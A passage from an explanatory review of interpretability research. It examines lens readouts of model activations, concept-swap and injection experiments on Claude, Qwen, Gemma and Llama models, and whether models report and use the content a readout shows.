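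That agreement is weak evidence of a disposition, since at the colon the model is about to say the word anyway. The researchers therefore also swapped the item for another. Let v_s be the lens vector for "Soccer" and v_t the one for "Rugby". The first step is to find the amounts a and b for which a·v_s + b·v_t best matches the model's vector h. The swap then exchanges the two amounts:

h' = h + (b − a) v_s + (a − b) v_t

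The swap exchanges the amounts of two directions in h and leaves everything else the same. If h holds 5 units of the soccer direction and 1 of the rugby direction, it holds 1 and 5 afterwards. After a swap at every token position, the model said that it had thought of rugby. The researchers chose new items at random from the same category, excluding the model's ten most likely answers, and the new item rose into the top five in 88% of trials. Nanda found only a weak positive effect on Qwen 3.6 27B.

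### The small part of a concept that gets it named

The swap shows that lens directions can change a report, but other directions that represent rugby might work equally well. To find out, Gurnee and colleagues built a vector for each concept without using the lens. They gave the model the prompt "Tell me about" followed by the concept, recorded the model's vector just before the reply, and subtracted the average of the vectors for 100 other concepts.

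They then split each concept vector into two parts. A search procedure combined positive amounts of 16 lens vectors to match the concept vector as closely as possible. This match is the lens part, and the rest is the remainder. At the median, the lens part held only 6% to 7% of the concept vector's variance. Variance here is proportional to squared length, so the lens part is about a quarter as long as the whole vector.

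The researchers repeated the naming test with each part, scaling all the changes to the same size.

| What they swapped | New item reached the top five |
|---|---|
| The two items' own lens vectors | 88% |
| The lens parts of the two concept vectors | 59% |
| The remainders | 5% |
| The remainders, with the relevant lens directions held at their normal values | 0% |

The last row explains why the remainder succeeded in a few cases. Later layers can apparently compute the concept from the remainder and write the concept back into the lens directions. When the researchers blocked that route, the remainder had no effect.

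In the original vector, the remainder is nearly four times as long as the lens part, so scaling both to the same size could have made the remainder look weaker than it is. A second experiment largely rules this out. When the researchers injected the parts instead of swapping them, the remainder produced few reports even at several times the strength, while the lens part produced nearly as many as a pure lens vector.

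### An injected concept that waits for the question

The injection experiment is the best evidence that content can be available for the model to say before anyone asks for it. It resembles the tests of injected thoughts on open models, except that Gurnee and colleagues began the model's reply with a claim to have detected a thought, after telling it that someone might have implanted one in its activations. The model only had to name the concept, so a default answer of No could not prevent it from doing so.

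Without any injection, the model's most likely answer was "elephant". That word was also near the top of the lens on the user's message, at the comma after "If so", which suggested that the model was reading its answer from the lens directions at those earlier positions. To test this, the researchers added a single lens vector throughout the user's message and nowhere else. When they added the vector for "lightning", the model reported lightning. Over 100 concepts, it named the injected one in most trials.

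The word "lightning" appeared nowhere in the text, so the model could not have copied it from the prompt. The vector made the model write "lightning" only at the point in its reply where it had to name the thought.

This timing is evidence against a constant push toward saying the word, but weaker evidence than it first seems. At most points in a reply, grammar and the preceding words leave little room for a noun like "lightning", so a mild constant push would stay hidden. Where the reply names the thought, almost any noun fits. Asking the model an unrelated open question, such as a request for any word at all, would show whether the concept comes out specifically in reports about thoughts or wherever there is room for it. The concept would be sayable in both cases, but only the first result would suggest that the model treats it as something to report.

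For the model to name the concept, attention has to carry it from the user's message to the reply. To find the heads responsible, the researchers used the model's weights to score each head on how strongly it passes on lens vectors and whether its output for each vector points more towards that vector than towards other tokens' vectors. When they set the output of the top 1% of heads in the middle band to zero, the rate at which the model reported an injected concept fell from 0.54 to 0.09. Disabling the same number of random heads in the same layers did not lower it. Disabling the top-scoring heads affected ordinary text prediction much less, changing the top token at 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the random heads.

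Some of that fall was to be expected, because the researchers injected a lens vector and chose heads that copy lens vectors. The result still shows that the reports depend on a small set of heads. In the same collection of commentaries, Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long, who study consciousness in AI systems, point out that the scores are averages, so heads that carry only some lens vectors, or carry them imperfectly, could score just as well.

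### A label that appears when the model has to name it

The model may also make content sayable only when a task requires it. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 the same short passage after two different questions, one asking for the next word and the other for that word's part of speech. Both required the model to take account of the grammar, but only the second required it to name the part of speech.

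After the first question, the model correctly continued with an adjective, "unacceptable", and the word "adjective" did not appear in the lens at any position in the passage. After the second, words for "adjective" appeared at three positions in the passage, and the model answered "adjective". A passage about past events gave the same pattern with the word "past". So did passages that differed in dialect, formality, tone and grammatical number, although for these the label sometimes also appeared at a few positions after the first question. The model's next words fitted the passage every time, such as "colour" after British spelling.

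The passage was identical under both questions, so the difference in the readouts must come from the question. But the question could merely be priming the model, since these models are easily primed by the words in a prompt and "part of speech" is closely related to "adjective". If priming explained the result, "noun" and "verb" should appear in the readout about as often as "adjective", so counting these wrong labels would show whether it does.

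If priming isn't the explanation, a blank readout can mean that the model lacks a sayable label for something while using it, even though it can produce the label when asked. Reading the lens during an ordinary task therefore shows what is sayable during that task, but may show little about what the model could say if asked.

### Why sayability does not keep rising with depth

A Jacobian-lens readout of Sonnet 4.5 shows abstract content mainly between about 38% and 92% of the model's depth, then shifts to the next token. This is why, at "ook", "orange" was easier to find in the middle layers than at the end. A readout at a single position can't show content becoming steadily easier to say up to the point of output, because the last layers select one token, which at most positions is unrelated to that content.

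Later tokens can still use "orange" even though it is lost in the last layers. Attention in a given layer reads the vectors at earlier positions as they were when they entered that layer, so a middle layer at a later token can read "orange" from the middle layers at "ook". Content that first appears near the top of the stack can be read only by the top layers at later positions, which leaves few layers to use it. This may be why the heads that carry lens vectors between positions are concentrated in the first half of the middle band.

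The same word can also do different jobs at different depths. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a sentence about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. They then asked it either to name the country or to name a country that the sentence did not describe. For 63 such items they removed the lens direction of the implied concept, here "France", in one of two ranges of layers:

| Layers where they removed "France" | Asked to name the country | Asked for a different country |
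|---|---|---|
| 38% to 54% of the depth | Little change | Says "France" about five times as often |
| 75% to 92% of the depth | Says "France" less often | Says "France" even less often than before |

In the late layers, the direction seems to push the model toward saying the word. In the earlier layers, the model seems to need the direction to avoid the word. Removing another country's direction at the same strength also raised the failure rate, but much less. A high rank for "France" at 45% of the depth could therefore mean either that the model is about to say "France" or that it is avoiding the word.

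It is less clear how much content can be available to say at once. The researchers estimate that about 25 lens vectors are active at a typical position in the middle band, but many of them are variants of one idea. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words read so far appeared in the lens's top 25 across all layers of the band, and only one or two appeared at any single layer. When all the words came from one category, nearly all 80 words in the category appeared after the model had read the first few, including words it had not yet reached, so a readout full of animal names can reflect just the general idea of animals.

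### How much of the result comes from the lens itself

The lens vector for "Rugby" is defined as the direction that, on average, most increases the model's tendency to produce "Rugby", so it is unsurprising that adding it makes the model say "Rugby". Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge at the outset that they expected some link between the lens and what the model reports because of how they built the lens, and they present the naming test as a confirmation of that link.

 

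To test whether lens directions matter more for report than other directions do, the researchers built concept vectors without the lens, then used the lens to split each vector into a lens part and a remainder. This split puts whatever resembles directions that raise the probability of words into the lens part, so the remainder was always likely to be worse at getting words said. But the definition does not guarantee the size of the gap, or that the remainder would lose its whole effect on naming once the lens directions were held fixed.

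The experiments on timing and questions depend less on the definition. The definition does not require an injected concept to stay out of the reply until the model has to name it, or a grammatical label to appear only after a question about grammar. The researchers also note that the same directions play a role in silent reasoning, which a link with report alone would not predict.

Butlin and his co-authors accept that some representations are specially available for report and reasoning, but they are less sure that these form one system. They argue that we should expect a method that selects directions for their effect on future tokens to find influential ones, even if each works through a separate mechanism. Nanda is more easily persuaded that the model has a working memory for intermediate results, and he regards the lens as a rough approximation of it.

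This disagreement matters for the comparison with the human brain. In global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many of its processes at once, including those that produce speech, so researchers treat a person's ability to report something as a sign that the person was conscious of it. Dehaene and Naccache count reportability among the close parallels with Claude, and note that the lens was designed to capture exactly this. Of the parallels, reportability therefore offers the least independent support for the comparison. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has subjective experience.

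### Concepts without a token and words without relations

A model can say a concept that has no single token. It can say "photosynthesis", for example, but the Jacobian lens shows only the fragment "phot". Butlin and his co-authors note that "sheepdog" may have no single token, while "Dog", "DOG" and "chien" may each have one for much the same idea. The lens can therefore miss some sayable concepts and count others several times. Nanda expects this mismatch between tokens and concepts to do more harm when researchers change a vector than when they only read it, because the errors in a direction then enter the model's computation.

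Gurnee and colleagues agree, and suspect that missing tokens explain some of their failed interventions. Their template lens, which has a vector for each whole word, removes part of the problem. The model answered "Russian" when asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*. Swapping the template for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven changed the answer to "German", but swapping the lens vectors for the first fragments of the two names did not.

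A list of words also has no grammar, a problem that longer phrases don't solve. "Dog", "man" and "bite" could all rank high whether the dog bit the man or the man bit the dog. The researchers acknowledge that the model may organize its concepts into relations that the lens can't show. For a yes/no question, the list can therefore show a sayable Yes without showing which question it answers. If "Yes" and "injection" both rank high, the model may be affirming that there was an injection, or affirming something else while the topic is still active.

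### Detecting and naming in legible transformers

Another line of work changes how a model is built to separate what it detects from what it can put into words. In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, Oskin (2026) trained small language models whose internal units are meant to be understandable from the start. Each unit in a multilayer perceptron computes two values between 0 and 1, A and B, and combines them as either A × B, which is high when both are high, or A × (1 − B), which is high when A is high and B is low. Training pushes the values towards 0 or 1 but leaves the unit free to write anything into the residual stream.

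This makes it possible to test, for the same units, whether their values are selective detectors and whether what they write decodes to a recognizable category of words. A value counts as a selective detector if it is usually close to 0 or 1 and varies with the text, and 78% of the values met that standard. With the logit lens, 38.7% of the units decoded to a recognizable category. Allowing either the logit lens or a tuned lens raised this to 65.3%, so many of the logit lens's failures came from reading units in the wrong coordinates. About 35% decoded to no recognizable category under either lens.

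The units without names seem to hold abstract content. Even in a deep layer, a single unit detected line breaks perfectly (AUC 1.00), but a pattern that responded to clause and sentence boundaries was spread over 21 units and matched no word in the vocabulary. Oskin concludes that abstract concepts have no matching words in the middle of the network and become decodable only in the last one or two layers.

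The paper's other results cast doubt on that conclusion as a general rule. The share of units that the logit lens could decode peaked in the middle layers and fell to about 10% in the last layer. After "It was the best of times, it was the", the tuned lens showed "opposite" in the middle of the network, well before "worst" ranked first. The rule may hold for the most abstract concepts, but it doesn't fit the middle band in Sonnet 4.5, where the Jacobian lens finds many abstract words.

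An editing experiment by Oskin bears more directly on the difference between saying a word and representing the concept. Oskin added "France" to the model in two ways and compared the resulting predictions with those the model makes after a real mention of France. Adding the average difference between the model's vectors in texts with and without France lowered the KL divergence between the two sets of predictions from 0.77 to 0.45 and promoted related words such as "Paris" and "French". Adding the token's own embedding mostly promoted the word "France" itself, and the divergence was between 13 and 30. Part of that gap may come from depth, since the embedding was added at a late layer, where little computation remained.

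Nobody asked these models to name what their units had detected. "Unnamed" here means only that the content could not be read with two particular lenses, so the models might still have been able to say it. They had only 12 layers and 125 million parameters, and each result comes from a single training run.

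## Whether the model uses what a readout shows

A model uses the content of a vector if changing that content changes what the model goes on to produce. Reading the vector can't establish this, because later layers might not depend on what the lens finds. Some authors use the word more loosely. *From Representation to Readout* (2026) calls information "used" when the model's own unembedding matrix exposes it at a layer, which measures readability without any intervention.

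### Exchanging a spider for an ant

Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the Jacobian lens shows it in the middle layers. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues used the swap that made the model report rugby instead of soccer to test whether the model uses "spider" to get its answer. They exchanged the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" directions in the model's vectors, at every token position and across a range of layers, and let the rest of the model run.

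The model then answered 6, so something in the later layers seems to have used the new animal to retrieve its number of legs. If the change had only pushed the model toward the word "ant", it would have answered "ant".

The two amounts differ from the words' scores, because the directions for related words overlap. Suppose the lens vectors v_s for "spider" and v_t for "ant" each have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.5, and that multiplying them with the model's vector h gives scores of 4.5 for "spider" and 3 for "ant". Most of the score for "ant" comes from the overlap. The amounts a of "spider" and b of "ant" have to satisfy

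a + 0.5b = 4.5

0.5a + b = 3

so h holds 4 units of "spider" and only 1 of "ant". After the swap it holds 1 and 4, and the scores are 3 and 4.5.

The procedure also works on words the model plans to write later. After the line "The soldier marched into the night," Sonnet 4.5 wrote a line ending in "the coming fight", and the lens showed "fight" before the model had started that line. When the researchers swapped "fight" for "light", the line ended in "morning light". The word before the rhyme also changed, so the model had been using the planned rhyme to choose the words leading up to it.

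### Two-hop questions

Gurnee and colleagues repeated the spider test on 50 factual questions with an unstated intermediate step, replacing the intermediate concept with a random one from the same category. The answer that fit the replacement became the model's top choice in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Random damage would rarely produce that particular answer, so these rates are good evidence that the models use the intermediate concept. The failures are harder to interpret, because the model may have answered without the concept or may have represented it in a form that doesn't match the direction for a single token.

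A related experiment supports the second explanation for at least some failures. The researchers swapped one concept for another under several questions, for example "France" for "China" in questions about the capital, the language and the continent. The expected answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. At normal strength, the swap succeeded in 42 of 48 trials with countries and in none with number words. The failures were concentrated where the original concept was already weak in the lens before the swap. The experiment doesn't show whether the model computes with small numbers in some other form.

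The vector for "ant" may already contain some of "6", which could explain all of these results without the model using the animal to find the answer. In the numerical example, the swap adds 3 units of v_t and removes 3 units of v_s. If the direction for "6" has an overlap of 0.3 with "ant" and 0.1 with "spider", the swap alone raises the score for "6" by 3 × (0.3 − 0.1) = 0.6. If this overlap explained the results, swapping the animal should work at the same depth as swapping 8 for 6 directly. On Sonnet 4.5, however, swapping the intermediate concept typically took effect about 17% of the model's depth earlier than swapping the answer. This suggests that the model uses the intermediate concept before it has computed the answer.

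The researchers also split each concept's vector into a lens part and a remainder, as they had for the naming test. To get the vector for each intermediate concept in 90 questions, they averaged the model's vectors over prompts that implied the concept in different ways, then subtracted the average for all the concepts. The lens part, built from 25 lens vectors, typically accounted for 10% to 15% of the variance.

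| What they swapped | Answer changed to match |
|---|---|
| The concepts' own lens vectors | 60% |
| The part built from lens vectors | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the concept's lens directions held at their normal values | 6% |

As in the naming test, the remainder seems to have its effect mostly through the lens directions. The drop from 28% to 6% may overstate how much of the effect goes through them, because holding the lens directions at their normal values also keeps the original concept in place, which favours the original answer.

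The exception is Qwen 3.6 27B, where Nanda found that swapping the answer always worked better. His explanation was that pairs like France and Paris are too closely related. Suppose the vector for a capital is roughly the vector for its country plus a fixed "capital city" vector c:

v_Paris ≈ v_France + c

v_Tokyo ≈ v_Japan + c

Subtracting one line from the other gives v_Tokyo − v_Paris ≈ v_Japan − v_France. Swapping the countries therefore makes nearly the same change to h as swapping the capitals, so a successful country swap doesn't show that the model derived the capital from the country. When asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, the model could compute "something French" and "a capital city" in parallel and add them.

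Nanda thinks this is unlikely for the Claude models, because the intermediate swap was clearly more effective than the answer swap in the layers between the two steps. That seems right. The problem is also less likely to affect the legs example, since no fixed vector is likely to turn every animal into its number of legs. The question remains open for Qwen until someone tests harder pairs.

### Readable without being used

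The same word can be equally readable in two tasks and matter in only one. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 eight short passages whose language was obvious but never named. With a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the Jacobian lens at similar rates whether the model had to name the language, answer a question that depended on it, continue the text, or say whether the passage changed language partway through. The researchers then swapped "Spanish" for "French" at the tokens of the question:

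| Task | Normal answer | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Does the passage change language? | Yes | Yes |

Across the eight passages, answers in the naming and reasoning tasks changed to match the swap almost every time, but the swap had little effect on continuation or on detecting a change. A researcher could not have predicted this difference from the lens alone.

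The swap covered only the question, though, so the model could still draw on the passage's own tokens while continuing the text. The result therefore shows that the word "Spanish" at the question tokens doesn't drive the continuation, but it doesn't rule out that the model uses the same direction within the passage.

Whether the model uses what is readable also depends on the token position. In two-hop questions like the one about Dallas, Gemma-3-4B-it used the state or country only at the city's name, although it was readable at the final token too. When Zahedi and colleagues made swaps at the city's name, they redirected the answer in up to 92% to 98% of cases. In a related experiment, they used questions that name a country and ask for its capital, and replaced the vector at "Russia" with the one from a prompt about Japan. Replacing it at layers up to 21 changed the answer to Tokyo, but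 from layer 22 the answer stayed Moscow. This suggests that the necessary information about the country had already reached later tokens by then, so the country's name could still be readable at its own token without affecting the answer.

Probes can also read information at a layer where adding it has little effect on the last layer. In *Encoded Early, Used Late*, Okamoto and Sarti (2026) had Llama-3.3-70B take part in simulated research discussions with partners who ranged from a school student to a professor and never stated their credentials. A probe identified the partner's level best at layer 8 of 80, with 79% accuracy against 25% for guessing, and was near chance by layer 40. The researchers then took pairs of dialogues that differed only in one participant's expertise and added the difference between the two dialogues' vectors at a single layer. The share of the effect that reached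 a probe at the last layer rose from 1% when they added the difference at layer 8 to 86% at layer 36. Random vectors of the same length produced no comparable rise.

Some of that contrast is expected, because a change in a later layer passes through fewer layers. The effect on the model's predictions is more informative. Changes in the late layers replaced about a third of the five most likely next tokens, while changes at layer 8 replaced almost none.

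### Used without being readable

A model can also rely on something the lens doesn't show. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 eleven passages of fixed-width lines and asked it to continue them. It broke its lines at about the right column, which requires some record of the line's length in characters, but almost no numbers appeared near the top of the Jacobian lens's ranking.

When they asked for the line's length instead, numbers appeared at twenty positions in one passage, and the model answered 46. Swapping every number in the forties for the corresponding one in the sixties changed the answer to 65. When they asked for the first letter of the count, numbers appeared at even more positions, although the model only had to write "F". The same swap changed the letter to "S", the first letter of every number in the sixties.

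When the model was continuing the text, the swap did not change its line breaks. This was almost guaranteed, because the vector contained hardly any of the number directions, so there was little to swap. The evidence that the model tracks the width is that it breaks lines correctly. A complete demonstration would have to find the count outside the lens directions and change it there.

Zahedi and colleagues come closer to a complete demonstration, using simpler content. They gave Gemma five examples, then a word to turn into its opposite or translate into French. When they replaced the whole vector at the word's token with another word's vector, the model gave the other word's opposite 80% of the time and its translation 88% of the time, so the model was clearly using that vector at later tokens to get the word. But at layer 4 the Jacobian lens ranked the word only about 200th at its own token,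 and swaps along the lens directions succeeded at most 7% of the time.

Country names, by contrast, ranked first or second at their own token from layer 1 onward. The researchers suggest that this is because the lens averages over many prompts. A name has much the same effect in every context, so averaging preserves it, while the effects of a word like "flat", which has 24 dictionary senses, partly cancel out. Words with more senses did rank lower. The gap is therefore partly due to the lens, and another lens might show the word.

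### What interventions can miss

A failed swap is weak evidence that the model doesn't use a concept, because the swap changes only a small part of the vector. In experiments by Zahedi and colleagues, Jacobian-lens swaps moved the vector by only 1% to 5% of its length. On questions about countries' capitals, 73% of the swaps succeeded at the best layer, compared with 99% when the researchers copied the whole vector from a prompt about the other country. On questions about which company makes a product, the figures were 45% and 95%. When the swaps failed, the model kept its original answer. Copying the whole vector gives a useful upper limit on the success rate, but it also copies everything else that differs between the two prompts, so it can't show which content mattered.

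Lens directions are also imprecise. Nanda points out that removing one leaves part of the concept behind, and that a stronger edit to remove the rest adds more of the direction's error to the vector.

Removing a word's direction may also only stop the model from saying the word. The naming and avoidance test showed that this was mainly what happened when "France" was removed in the late layers of Sonnet 4.5. Gurnee and colleagues tried to avoid this problem in a broader experiment. At each token, they removed the ten most active lens directions across a range of layers, except those for the model's ten most likely outputs. Over the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-hop questions fell to nearly zero, while performance on multiple-choice knowledge questions and sentiment classification was almost unaffected. Performance on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model could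 write out its reasoning than when it had to answer directly. This fits the idea that the model uses lens-readable content for unwritten intermediate steps, though such a broad removal can't show which concept was needed.

Whether a model can use some content may also depend on information that no word expresses. In *Beyond the Training Horizon*, Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) studied small looped transformers, which pass their vectors through the same few layers many times. In one task, the model follows a chain of relations, using one at a time, and each relation's vector changes after the model uses it. At a step beyond the lengths seen in training, the researchers replaced a relation's vector with its used version before the model had used it, and accuracy fell from 93.8% to 9.4%. Adding one direction, the average difference between the vectors of unused and used relations, restored accuracy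 to 93.8%. Adding a random direction of the same length left it at 9.4%.

The added direction is the same for every relation, so it can't supply the information about which relation comes next. The vector must still have contained that information in a form the model no longer used. These are tiny models trained on artificial tasks, but a similar marker in a language model would not show up in a list of words.

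### What the scores for Yes and No leave out

*What do your logits know?* measures how much information is lost between the full vector and a yes/no answer. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and their co-authors at Apple showed three vision-language models computer-generated scenes of three to ten objects and asked questions such as whether the image contained a blue sphere. They then trained probes to recover details of the scene from different parts of the computation. These are some of the results for Qwen3-VL-8B:

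| What the probe received | Colour of the object | Size of the object | Average error in counting the other objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full vector at the best layer | 85% | 89% | 0.60 |
| Tuned-lens scores for Yes and No at every layer | 62% | 81% | 1.13 |
| Final logits of the top tokens, two for each layer in the model | 85% | 81% | 1.27 |
| Final logits of Yes and No | 14% | 56% | 1.78 |
| Baseline | 12% | 50% | 2.00 |

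The final scores for Yes and No contain almost no information about the object's colour, but the same two scores followed through all the layers contain a good deal. A lean can therefore move from layer to layer for reasons unrelated to whether the object is there. The models also kept details that the question hadn't mentioned. These details could be recovered, but they didn't change the probability of answering yes.

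Reading a single middle layer through the tuned lens loses more information. The vectors were most informative in the middle of the model, but the lens's scores there were almost always less informative than the final logits.

On ordinary photographs, the tuned lens readout often switched between yes and no several times before it settled. It switched more often when the researchers added noise to the image or asked about an inconspicuous object. Under heavy noise, the middle layers often still leaned toward yes while the final answer moved toward no. The paper suggests that noise may prolong the model's "internal deliberation", but the researchers didn't change any of these leans to test whether doing so affected later layers.

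### Testing whether a lean is a decision

A lean is a decision if the later layers keep its sign and the model's output depends on it. The strong lean toward Yes near layer 60 in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B fails the first condition whenever the model answers No. Testing the second condition requires an intervention on the lean, and the size of the intervention matters. Zahedi and colleagues added a word's logit-lens direction, scaled to the same length as the final token's vector, to that vector. From layers 6 to 8 onward, this made the model say the chosen word at least 90% of the time, even though the word was the answer to a different question. A large enough push toward Yes will therefore produce a Yes even if the model was not using its own lean.

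The change should stay within the range that leans normally cover. Let d be the lens vector for Yes minus the one for No, and let L be the lean at the chosen layer. Ignoring normalization, the smallest change to h that turns L into a new lean L' is

h' = h + (L' − L) d / ‖d‖²

If the Yes and No vectors are equally long, swapping Yes and No changes the lean from L to L' = −L. This is a poor choice when the boundary between Yes and No cases is not zero. In the earlier set of eight questions, the Yes cases had an average lean of −1.75, the No cases −3.75, and the midpoint m was −2.75. A swap would turn −1.75 into +1.75, which is further toward Yes than any real case. Setting L' = 2m − L instead gives −3.75, the average lean of the No cases. Researchers should choose the midpoint and the layer using a separate set of questions.

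The choice of direction should depend on the token position. In Zahedi and colleagues' experiments, logit-lens directions worked best for setting the final token's output, while Jacobian-lens directions worked best for changing the information later tokens get from an earlier one.

Two controls make the result interpretable. One makes a change of the same size in a random direction, and the other copies in the whole vector from a closely matched question with the opposite answer.

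| Reversing the lean | Copying the whole vector | Random direction | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer flips | Answer flips | No change | The output depends on the lean |
| No change | Answer flips | No change | The output depends on this vector, but not on the lean |
| No change | No change | No change | The output does not depend on this layer and position |
| Answer flips | Answer flips | Answer flips | The answer is fragile, and the test says nothing about the lean |

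The lean should be called a decision only if the first pattern holds for most questions in a new set, both from Yes to No and from No to Yes, and the later layers normally keep the lean's sign.

Even then, the model may only be carrying the word "Yes" forward to its output. Testing whether it uses the lean as a verdict requires a prompt where the verdict determines some other word. Gurnee and colleagues ran such a test with a choice between A and B. The prompt gave a history of choices ending in A, said that the last outcome had made the model happy or sad, and asked it to consider whether to repeat or switch before answering with one letter. At the end of the prompt, the lens showed words like "repeat" in the happy version and "switch" in the sad one. When the researchers exchanged the directions for these words between the two versions, A changed to B and B to A, although they hadn't touched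 the directions for the letters.

A prompt could ask the model to write "apple" if a statement is true and "chair" if it is false. If the model uses its lean between Yes and No as its answer, reversing the lean from Yes to No should change "apple" to "chair". When the prompt swaps the two words, the same reversal should change "chair" to "apple". If the reversal makes the model write "No" instead, or has no effect, the lean controls at most whether the model writes "Yes" or "No".
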